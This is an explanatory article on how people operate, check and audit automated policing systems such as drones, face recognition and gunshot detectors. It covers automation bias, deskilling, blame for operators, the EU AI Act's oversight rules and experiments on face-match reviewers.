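# Human supervision of automated and semiautonomous policing systems

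## What is being automated in policing and what the human operator does

Human supervision of automated policing is the work people do when a police force automates part of its patrol, surveillance or crime analysis. The automated systems include camera drones, wheeled and four-legged robots, number-plate readers, gunshot detectors, face-matching software, programs that forecast where crime will occur and programs that draft officers' reports. Few of them complete a police task alone. A person launches the drone, looks at the face match or corrects the draft, and a person is responsible for the result.

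An operator runs or watches an automated or semiautonomous policing system. Some operators are sworn officers with powers of arrest, and others are civilians. A reviewer checks a system's output, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. Operators and reviewers may both answer to a ranking supervisor, a senior officer who approves or audits their work and may never use the system.

### One emergency call

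Suppose a shopkeeper calls the police to report that a man holding what looks like a gun has emptied the till and walked off. Each step in the response described below is used by police somewhere, though no single force handles such a call in exactly this way. The control room and the drone are drawn from US practice, and the face match from practice in England and Wales.

A call-taker listens to the shopkeeper and types the details into computer-aided dispatch, the software police use to log calls and assign officers. The software only stores and routes the call, and the call-taker can close it by deciding that it needs no response. A gunshot detection system, by contrast, uses microphones and an algorithm to locate gunfire and can open a dispatch record by itself. It also produces an alert, a machine's notice that something may need police attention. Alerts from gunshot detectors and number-plate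 readers can go straight to patrol officers, according to *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a brief from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre funded by the US National Institute of Justice. Control-room staff receive the same alert and can look through nearby cameras, but the officer in the car may be the first person able to stop the process.

The shopkeeper's call also appears in the real-time crime centre, a control room where staff watch cameras, number-plate readers, drones and alerts and pass information to officers. Software maps the nearby cameras, searches footage for a particular vehicle or style of clothing, and in some centres flags objects such as guns when they appear on camera. Chiefs and sheriffs have told PERF (2026), a US research body for police leaders, that plate readers can locate a vehicle of interest in seconds. A control-room analyst decides which flags to examine and what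 to tell officers by radio, phone or dispatch message, and can drop a weak lead before it reaches anyone. Some agencies receive thousands of emergency calls a month, so the analyst also determines which calls get no such help, mostly by not looking at them.

In a drone as first responder (DFR) programme, an operator decides whether to send a drone from a fixed launch point, and the drone often arrives before officers do. According to CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, the operator weighs the weather, the type of call, the distance and any competing call, and can refuse the launch, divert the drone in flight or bring it back. Flock Safety's Aerodome software can instead assess whether a call warrants a drone and send the nearest one, so the operator can only divert or recall it.

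If the man has gone before the drone arrives, a shop camera may still have caught his face. An investigator can then ask for retrospective facial recognition, which searches stored photographs for a face in an image from an earlier event. The software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. In England and Wales, according to the UK government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a specially trained reviewer compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and considers the other evidence. Either of them can reject the match. Live facial recognition, which compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, leaves less time. The system raises an alert, and an officer on the street decides what to do, if anything. A force can also exclude facial recognition by policy, as Cobb County police in Georgia do in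 their real-time crime centre because residents worried about false matches.

Finally, an officer meets someone who may be the man from the shop. Machines can supply a photograph, a location and live video from above, but the officer must supply the legal grounds. To arrest someone after a live face alert, for instance, an officer in England and Wales must have reasonable grounds to think that the person committed an offence and that the arrest is justified. The officer can still decide not to act, but arrives with a belief that a call-taker, an analyst, a drone camera, an algorithm and a reviewer may all have helped to form, and cannot easily tell what each contributed.

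The officer also has to write a report of the encounter. Software can produce a first draft from body-worn camera audio. The blog post *Week 10* (2025) describes the officer then reviewing and finalising the draft. Police1, a trade news site, reports that deputies in Montana use drafts made from body-camera video. After the officer signs the report, often no one else who was at the encounter checks it.

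### The jobs

The shopkeeper's call did not involve a robot minder, a crime analyst or an auditor. A minder watches or steers a ground robot. The word comes from *Automated Policing* (2018), in which the law professor Elizabeth Joh imagined armed police robots with "human minders employed at a safe distance". A crime analyst usually starts once officers have filed their reports and looks for patterns across them, whereas a control-room analyst supports officers during a call. An auditor examines the programme itself.

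| Job | Input | Decision | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot | Call details, live video, weather, battery and airspace data | Whether to launch, where to fly, what to film | Refuse a launch, take manual control, divert or recall the drone |
| Robot minder | The robot's cameras, sensors and position | Where to send it and when to take over | Override or stop it, if the minder is watching |
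| Control-room analyst | Emergency calls, camera feeds, plate and gunshot alerts | Which alerts to pursue and what to tell officers | Drop or correct a lead, but not intercept an alert that goes straight to patrol |
| Face-match reviewer | The image from the incident and the candidate list | Whether any candidate is the same person | Reject every candidate and end that line of inquiry |
| Crime analyst | Past reports, maps and software forecasts | Which places or patterns to put before commanders | Discard or qualify a forecast; commanders deploy the patrols |
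| Officer who signs a machine-drafted report | The draft, the recording and the officer's own memory | Whether the draft is accurate and complete | Correct it, or discard it and write another |
| Auditor | Logs, error rates, complaints and samples of cases | Whether the programme works and obeys the rules | Recommend or order changes, depending on the body; rarely stop a case in progress |

Agencies divide this work in different ways. In Miami Beach, a civilian flies the drone while a sworn officer works the radio. Civilians cost less and often have better analytical skills, but CJTTEC points out that a sworn officer watching the video has the authority to judge whether it gives probable cause for an arrest. Job titles can also be misleading, since the person the UK government calls a facial recognition "operator" does a reviewer's job.

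### Remote control, partial autonomy and the loop

Police robots differ in how much they do between human commands. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari place them along a spectrum in *Regulating Police Robots*. Teleoperation, at one end, is direct remote control by a person, as when an officer steers a bomb-disposal robot towards a suspicious bag. Some teleoperated robots help a little, for example by stopping short of an obstacle. A semiautonomous system does part of the task itself and leaves the rest to an operator. For example, a drone flies to an address the operator has typed in, and the operator watches the video and chooses what to look at. At the far end, the operator sets a general goal, and some robots can patrol with nobody watching. The same robot may work in all of these ways on different tasks, so its specification reveals little about what its operator is doing at a given moment.

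Another pair of terms describes whether the machine needs a person's approval to act. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. For example, a match from a retrospective face search may go no further until a reviewer confirms it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when a gunshot sensor triggers a drone launch and the operator can only call the drone back. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, liken the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A small software change can turn one into the other. A drone that waits for the operator to press "approve" has a human in the loop, but reprogramming it to take off after ten seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" puts that human on the loop.

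Baum and Laux still count a compulsory sign-off as a gate when it has become routine. The phrase "human in the loop" therefore describes a person's position in the process, not how carefully they check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that approval becomes rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises, and that monitoring depends on vigilance that fades. The labels also apply to one decision at a time. When a gunshot alert goes straight to patrol, no human is in the loop for the alert, but the officer who receives it is in the loop for any stop that follows.

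### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a reviewer might confirm the first face on a candidate list because the software ranked it first, or an analyst might overlook a fight on a camera that has raised no alert.

Deskilling is the loss of skill or knowledge that people stop practising when a machine takes over a task. Joh gives the example of London cab drivers, whose memorised street map matters less now that phones give directions, and asks what will happen to officers' knowledge of people and neighbourhoods. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of cancer clinics, a worker who planned radiation treatment with an AI tool said they had become slower at this without the tool.

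### Controlling, checking and auditing

People often use "supervision" for three tasks that call for different skills and fail in different ways.

Controlling a machine means directing it while it acts, as drone pilots and robot operators do. They need to understand the machine's surroundings and have a reliable link to it. They fail by reacting late or losing track of where the machine is.

Checking means judging a single output before anyone relies on it, as when a reviewer examines a suggested face match or an officer reads an automatically drafted report. Having something independent to compare the output with, such as the original image or recording, matters more than speed. The typical mistake is accepting the output too easily.

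Auditing means examining the whole programme across many cases to determine how often its alerts are wrong, whom the errors affect, whether staff follow the policy and whether the force should keep the system. An auditor can find patterns that are not visible in a single case, such as false matches that mostly affect one ethnic group. The findings usually come too late to help the people in the cases examined.

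*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight slightly differently. Real-time oversight means being able to halt or override a single output, systemic oversight means redesigning or retraining a system after studying many outputs, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. Controlling and checking would both count as real-time oversight, but for policing it seems better to separate them, because a drone pilot and a face-match reviewer share almost no skills or information. Systemic and compliance oversight both belong to auditing, though different bodies may do them.

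An assurance about one task can easily be mistaken for an assurance about all three. The UK government states that officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a suggested face match, which is an assurance about checking. It is much less confident about auditing. It calls the oversight of police facial recognition fragmented and names five public bodies, besides the courts, that share the work. The New Statesman reported in 2026 that one of the five, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, has no control over how forces deploy the technology. Similarly, a drone programme may have excellent pilots but nobody who assesses whether the flights were worthwhile.

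### How common these systems were in 2026

Drones had spread widely among US police by 2026, but the available counts measure different things. CJTTEC estimates that about 1,700 US agencies use drones in some capacity. It says only several dozen have DFR programmes, though the exact number is unknown. Many more have permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, which requires a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but holding a waiver does not show that an agency flies this way. The FAA sped up its waiver process in April 2025. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had obtained a waiver under the new process, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. By late November, the FAA's own list had 1,600 entries.

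In March 2026 the drone maker Skydio announced that 12 agencies had approval for one pilot to fly up to four drones at once, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported. CJTTEC cites an EFF estimate that more than 150 agencies have real-time crime centres, and an estimate of more than 300 from the centres' own association. Much of the difference may come from what each counts as a centre.

British police run more than 25,000 retrospective face searches a month on the national database. According to the government, 13 forces had used live facial recognition by November 2025. *England* (2026), an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, names three more: Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley. That makes at least 16 of the 43 forces in England and Wales. The Home Office has promised 50 camera vans, enough for every force to have one.

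Counts of official programmes miss some police use of AI. A speaker in the National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* warns police leaders that their officers and deputies already use AI, possibly without a policy or approval.

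## Arguments about the operator's role and the legal case for human oversight

Legal scholars began debating the role of people who would supervise police robots before most police forces had any. Joh, whose 2018 article supplied the phrase "human minders", asked readers to imagine that machines had taken over much of ordinary policing. In this scenario, fleets of robots, some of them armed, patrol the streets and the air. They identify people by biometric traits, search several databases at once and keep their recordings indefinitely. Self-driving cars have ended the traffic stop as Americans know it. Many officers now supervise the machines from a safe distance.

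The idea is more plausible than it sounds, because patrol work differs from its popular image. Studies going back more than fifty years found that patrol officers spend most of a shift driving around, waiting, directing traffic and settling disputes, and seldom arrest anyone. Joh notes that a well-known ranking of 702 jobs put security guards at high risk of automation but not patrol officers, although the two jobs overlap a good deal.

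Joh used the thought experiment to ask how society should respond if officers lose skills to machines, whether courts should keep deferring to police judgement when a machine has done much of the judging, and which neighbourhoods would be most affected.

Joh expects the most heavily policed neighbourhoods to get automated decisions first. Residents there would face decisions they cannot inspect, carried out by machines whose operators are miles away. The United States has nearly 18,000 police agencies, each with its own budget and politics, and even within one city some areas get far more police attention than others. Chicago's gunshot sensors fit Joh's prediction, since the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, found them in the 12 police districts with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. Homicide is also concentrated in low-income, mostly Black parts of the city, so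 the placement does not by itself prove discrimination, though residents of those districts bear the burden of any false alerts either way.

### Deskilling and the law's trust in police experience

Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, discusses skill and deference at length. Joh starts from a 1950s account of metalworkers who became machine operators and gradually lost their technical knowledge, and expects police to lose skills in the same way wherever machines take over their tasks. Many police tasks could be automated, including issuing traffic tickets, doing paperwork, conducting surveillance and finding patterns across cases. One US patent outlines a driverless police car that would collect an arrested person, check for outstanding warrants, read out the person's rights and arrange bail.

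Joh worries less about officers forgetting how to fill in forms than about them losing the ability to notice that something is wrong on a street, because US law gives that ability special weight. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, but police may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than an arrest requires. The Supreme Court set out that standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In that case, a Cleveland officer with decades of experience stopped and frisked three men after watching them study a shop. The court upheld the stop partly because of what an officer could infer from such experience. Courts have since credited trained officers with seeing meaning in conduct that would look innocent to anyone else.

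A patrol officer who has spent five years following forecasts and alerts has made few unaided judgements of suspicion and has rarely found out whether they were right. A court that defers to the officer's experience may therefore be relying on experience the officer lacks.

Joh calls police deskilling inevitable but relies mostly on analogies with factories and armies, and offers no measurements of officers' skill before and after automation. It is also unclear how skilled officers were to begin with. Joh cites critics who complain that courts defer to all officers without considering each officer's training or record. If they are right, the problem is the legal doctrine, and automation mainly makes that problem harder to ignore.

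Automation could also change how many officers there are and whom they meet. More than half of US local departments employ fewer than ten officers. Joh thinks that small agencies might shrink to a core of staff who run the systems, while big cities might use cheap machines to police more. Limited staff and hostile residents force a department to choose what to enforce, and a network of sensors would not face these limits. Dull tasks, such as helping at a road accident, give officers a reason to talk to people who are not suspects, and community policing depends on such contacts. Optimists hope that machines will free officers for more of these contacts, but Joh suspects that automating the tasks will remove the occasions for them.

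Officers may have their own objections. In Chicago, an administrative law judge found that the police department had broken state labour law by expanding its use of body cameras without negotiating with the union. A plan to replace patrols with robots would presumably meet stronger resistance.

### Alerts that officers use in unplanned ways

Researchers who study automation use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can replace one piece of human work and leave everything around it unchanged. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, applies the idea to an audit in which Chicago's inspector general examined ShotSpotter, a commercial gunshot detection service.

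Chicago police intended to use ShotSpotter to respond to individual alerts. A company analyst confirms or rejects the software's classification of each sound, and officers go to the location. If they stop someone because of the alert, they must record its number. The inspector general found 1,056 stops with a matching number between January 2020 and the end of May 2021. A text search found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but had not been matched to an alert. The auditors sampled 72 of these and found that about 18% did correspond to an alert. In ten others, officers had cited past alerts in general as a reason for a stop or a frisk. One officer described "an area known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications". One of the ten encounters led to an arrest.

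The ten reports suggest that officers used past alerts this way in about 190 of the 1,366 reports, if the sample was typical, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 320. The finding is still important because no directive told officers how many alerts make a street suspicious, or over what period. Officers were using a detector of single gunshots to judge whole neighbourhoods, even though its alerts rarely led to documented evidence of gun crime. Requiring a human to approve each alert would not prevent this practice, because it does not depend on any particular alert.

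Courts seem unlikely to stop police from relying on machine alerts. In 2018 Joh predicted that judges would accept human judgements informed by machines because "reasonable suspicion" is a flexible standard, and the early ShotSpotter cases support this prediction. In 2020 a federal appeals court likened the service to an anonymous tipster and held that two alerts, together with other facts, justified a stop, though it doubted that one alert alone would. In 2022 a Massachusetts court accepted an alert as part of the grounds for a stop, but only as a sign of a *potential* gunshot. Joh expects judges to treat vague references to past alerts much like claims that a stop took place in a "high crime area", which officers seldom have to prove.

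### Why operators are least prepared when they are most needed

Bainbridge (1983) gave an earlier and more exact account of the worry about lost skills in *Ironies of Automation*. Drawing on industrial plants and aircraft, she argued that automating a process can make the work left to humans more difficult.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong. An operator who once brought an industrial plant smoothly to a new setting may, after a long spell of watching, overshoot, correct and overshoot again, making it hard to tell whether the plant or the operator is at fault.

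Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that background. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that long.

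Vigilance studies found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Supervision has a deeper problem when engineers have installed a computer because its decisions are better than a person's. Bainbridge called the supervisor's job in this case "an impossible task", because the person has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to reject.

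Drone pilots could easily get out of practice at flying by hand. On most calls the drone flies itself to the address and the pilot works the camera, so a pilot might go months without steering manually in wind or between buildings. If a sensor then fails above a busy road, a pilot who has spent the shift clicking on a map has to fly precisely. A pilot in charge of four drones would first have to work out what the failing one had been doing.

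The comparison with a chemical plant is imperfect. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer where shutdown is simple and cheap, and many small drones can hover, land or return to base by themselves. The problem may therefore affect pilots' judgement more than their flying. A pilot who has watched hundreds of uneventful calls must still decide within seconds whether the object in a man's hand is a gun, and sending the drone home does not help with that decision.

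Bainbridge proposes several practical remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make systems fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is too late. Training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. All this costs money, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get so little practice in ordinary work. A police chief who buys drones to save staff time may have to spend some of that time on training and practice.

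### Who takes the blame

Better training would not settle who is responsible for a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and inferring it from another tank misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers mostly blamed human error.

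Thirty years later, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. They responded wrongly to a recoverable stall, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports focused on the pilots. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls.

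The closest parallel to police robots is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators reported that the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove. Before that report appeared, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver but not the company.

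A robot minder would be in much the same position. Suppose a patrol robot knocks over a child while its minder, responsible for six robots, is watching another robot's camera feed. The log will record that the minder had a stop button and did not press it, but probably not why a manager assigned six robots to one person or why the vendor chose that setting for the obstacle sensor.

Elish's cases are a few famous accidents, so they cannot show how common this is, and the operators in each case did make mistakes. Elish also describes a case in which the blame fell on the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and months of inquiry came before the publicity. The people most exposed to unfair blame are therefore probably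 those who have a limited view of the system and limited control over it when something goes wrong in public. That describes a robot minder quite well, but it fits a face-match reviewer less well because a reviewer can reject every candidate. It seems fair to blame a reviewer for a careless comparison, but not for a poor photograph or a badly chosen database.

### Encounters that may stay with people

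Joh's thought experiment may overstate how much police work machines can do. *Why police robots will not become human-like* (*AI & Society*, 2026) argues that robots cannot take over open-ended encounters. A speeding offence is defined in advance, but a call about shouting next door could turn out to be an assault, a mental health crisis or a loud television. The officer finds out which by talking to people, who may calm down or get angrier as a result.

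Police encounters that depend on conversation often need someone with the authority to overlook a minor offence, make a promise and answer for the decision afterwards. Better software would not supply that authority or accountability. This is a stronger reason for keeping a person involved than the claim that machines cannot handle the conversation, because they can already converse fluently and may improve further.

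If robots take the routine work and leave the open-ended encounters to officers, officers would face Bainbridge's problem again. A higher proportion of their encounters would be hard, and they would have fewer easy ones in which to learn how to talk to people. Where a robot reaches the scene first, its operator would have to manage the encounter through a loudspeaker and a screen.

### What the EU AI Act requires

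The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed legal requirements, including human oversight, for a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, and several police uses, such as certain tools for assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend. A camera drone does not count as high-risk just because police fly it.

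Article 14 of the Act concerns design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
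- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. In England and Wales, where the Act does not apply, the investigating officer's second look may be less independent, because that officer already knows the reviewer's answer.

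The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A national parliament can therefore exempt its police, even though a false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

The police force that uses a system is its "deployer" and has separate duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the output of a retrospective face search.

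The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

A right to override a machine is of little use to someone who cannot tell when it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed about 40 such policies from around the world and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. According to Green, the evidence, much of it from experiments on automation bias, suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Workload also makes oversight harder, a point Green made about an algorithm behind Gmail's spam protection, whose human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes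 practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Green's more serious charge is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools. The promise of a human check reassures the public, so an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it.

Suppose a police force limits its face searches because it has no one to review the matches, and those searches produce 100 false matches a year. It then appoints reviewers, who catch 60% of false matches. If the number of searches stays the same, 40 false matches a year get through instead of 100. If the force feels reassured and runs three times as many searches, 120 get through. The extra searches might also solve more crimes, so this does not settle whether the force should run them. But the reviewers' catch rate is of little use for estimating total harm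 without knowing how much their presence increases the use of the tool.

Human intervention can also make an output harder to trust. Joh's 2022 article describes the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago police arrested in 2020 over a fatal shooting. According to the Associated Press, ShotSpotter's algorithm classified the crucial sound as a firework with 98% confidence, and a company employee relabelled it as a gunshot. ShotSpotter disputes this account. Williams spent eleven months in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

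The best reply to Green is probably that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A defence lawyer can ask an officer why they believed a match, and a chief can retrain or dismiss an officer who believes matches too easily, but neither can do this with software. A human decision also keeps legal authority with someone who has sworn to use it properly. These are good reasons to give a person real control over the outcome. When an operator supervises six robots and can only press a stop button, the same reasoning comes close to recommending a moral crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame for a system they barely control.

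The AI Act partly addresses Green's objection by requiring trained overseers with the authority to overrule the system. But awareness of automation bias does not eliminate it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain approval through a democratic public review before adopting it.

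*Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (Angelika Adensamer and Lukas Daniel Klausner, 2021) contrasts the "retail" bias of humans with the "wholesale" bias of algorithms. A prejudiced officer harms the people they deal with, while a biased algorithm can repeat the same error for everyone it processes, in every district that uses it. A reviewer who sees one candidate list at a time is unlikely to notice such an error, so finding it is a job for auditors. However, a single correction can fix wholesale bias everywhere, whereas a force has to deal with prejudiced officers one by one.

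The two kinds of bias can also add up. In Chicago, sensor placement determined which neighbourhoods produced alerts, and individual officers then decided whom to stop based on those alerts.

### Which claims evidence could settle

Bainbridge's claim is among the easiest to test. A force could have its drone pilots fly a set course by hand every few months and time their recovery from a simulated fault. If pilots who rarely fly by hand did as well as those who practise every shift, the claim would be wrong for that job. Deskilling among officers on the street is harder to measure because there is no agreed test of how well an officer judges what is suspicious. The share of stops that produce evidence is a partial measure, but it also depends on where an officer works and whom the officer chooses to stop.

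To test Elish's claim, researchers would need to compare the blame each operator received with the control that operator had, across a large set of incidents that includes obscure ones. To test Joh's expectation about the courts, they would only need to count rulings. Whether people in trouble are owed a human officer and how much blame an overloaded operator deserves are moral questions, which evidence can inform but not settle.

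Green's two claims need different evidence. Researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without oversight rules to find out whether the rules lead agencies to adopt worse tools, and the agencies would probably differ in other ways too. A force could test whether reviewers can do the job by mixing known false matches into the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they reject.

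## Experiments on people who check an algorithm's output

Psychologists have run versions of that test for more than a decade, mostly in laboratories and passport offices. They show people faces for which the right answer is already known and count the mistakes. A few researchers have also given police officers advice from a mock algorithm and recorded what the officers did with it.

### Choosing a face from a candidate list

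People recognise friends easily, even in poor photographs, but are much worse at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger. Professional experience does not necessarily help. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that passport officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing photo ID with the person in front of them.

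A candidate list makes the task harder, because software has already searched a large database for the faces most easily confused with the one in question. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people perform with such lists. They ran photographs from real Australian passport applications through commercial software, which searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, pick the right face.

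In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit got 45% of the adult lists and 39% of the children's lists right. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list. It compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers, who used this software in their daily work, and seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces. The untrained group got 47.6% right, the passport officers 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%. A person who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50% but identified no fraudsters.

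Passport officers with more years in the job did no better than newer ones. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so a manager who chose staff by experience would often have picked the wrong people.

The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person much less often. Avoiding wrong picks is probably the more valuable skill in police work, since a wrong pick can send officers to an innocent person's door. Only seven examiners took part, so the 69% figure is rough, and the experiment could not separate the effect of their training from any talent they already had.

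The test was harder than some police searches because two-thirds of the applicants were children, adolescents or young adults, and the two photographs of each older adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But passport photographs are much clearer than most stills from a shop camera. White and colleagues estimated that human error would halve the accuracy the software achieved in benchmark tests. That software is now more than a decade old, so the estimate is not a reliable guide to current systems. Their explanation that a good algorithm with a huge database finds very convincing lookalikes still seems right.

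### Better algorithms leave harder mistakes

Face-matching software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones involve people who look more alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how this affects reviewers. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and selected pairs of different people whose scores fell into three bands. An algorithm would wrongly match pairs in the lowest band at a setting that lets through one in 1,000 pairs of different people, but not at one that lets through one in 10,000. The highest band ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person, without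 revealing the algorithm's decision.

The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. They also rejected a third of the true matches, perhaps partly because most of the pairs they saw showed different people.

Reviewers accept a larger share of false matches when the software's setting is strict, but this is not a reason for police to loosen it, because far fewer false matches get through overall. Suppose that software makes ten million comparisons between different people. If it is set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them approve 850. At one per 100,000, it produces 100, and reviewers who accept 21% approve 21. However, the reviewer's approval adds less protection to each match at the strict setting. A detective should therefore be less reassured by a reviewer's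 confirmation when the software is good, because any remaining error is likely to involve a close lookalike.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. In the highest band, volunteers accepted roughly 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst, although all four were about equally accurate by themselves. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when choosing software. That seems sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one unusually similar pair could account for much of the difference. Researchers should repeat the comparison with many more faces before a police force buys software on this basis.

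### What happens when reviewers know the machine's answer

A police reviewer usually knows that software proposed the face. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how such knowledge affected 343 volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to a human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels were right only half the time.

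| Label shown | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels were no more accurate than chance, but volunteers accepted false matches more often, by eight percentage points, when the label said "same" rather than "different". The effect was the same whether they were told the label came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify faces said they distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. The effect therefore seems to come from a reluctance to disagree with an answer already given, rather than from special trust in computers.

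To work out what had changed, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. If *H* is the share of true matches a person accepts and *F* the share of false matches, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is higher when someone distinguishes same from different more reliably. The criterion, *c*, is higher when someone demands more similarity before saying "same". The labels did not detectably change *d′*, but *c* was 0.27 for pairs labelled "different people" and 0.05 for pairs labelled "same person". The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but needed less convincing.

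Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had suspected that labels distract people from the faces, which should have lowered *d′*. In their experiment, a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer on 60% of trials, the wrong answer on 20% and "unresolved" on the rest. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants followed the labels even after being told to ignore them. Hiding a score from reviewers is therefore likely to work better than telling them to disregard it.

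Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that labels have more influence when masks make the faces harder to see. A blurred still from a shop camera might well have the same effect, although masks and blur hide different things.

*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated facial recognition system than without it. But they were still less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and let some of its mistakes stand. This happened even when the system's only mistakes were on easy pairs, which people normally judged correctly more than 89% of the time. If reviewers miss errors on easy pairs, they are a poor safeguard against errors on difficult ones.

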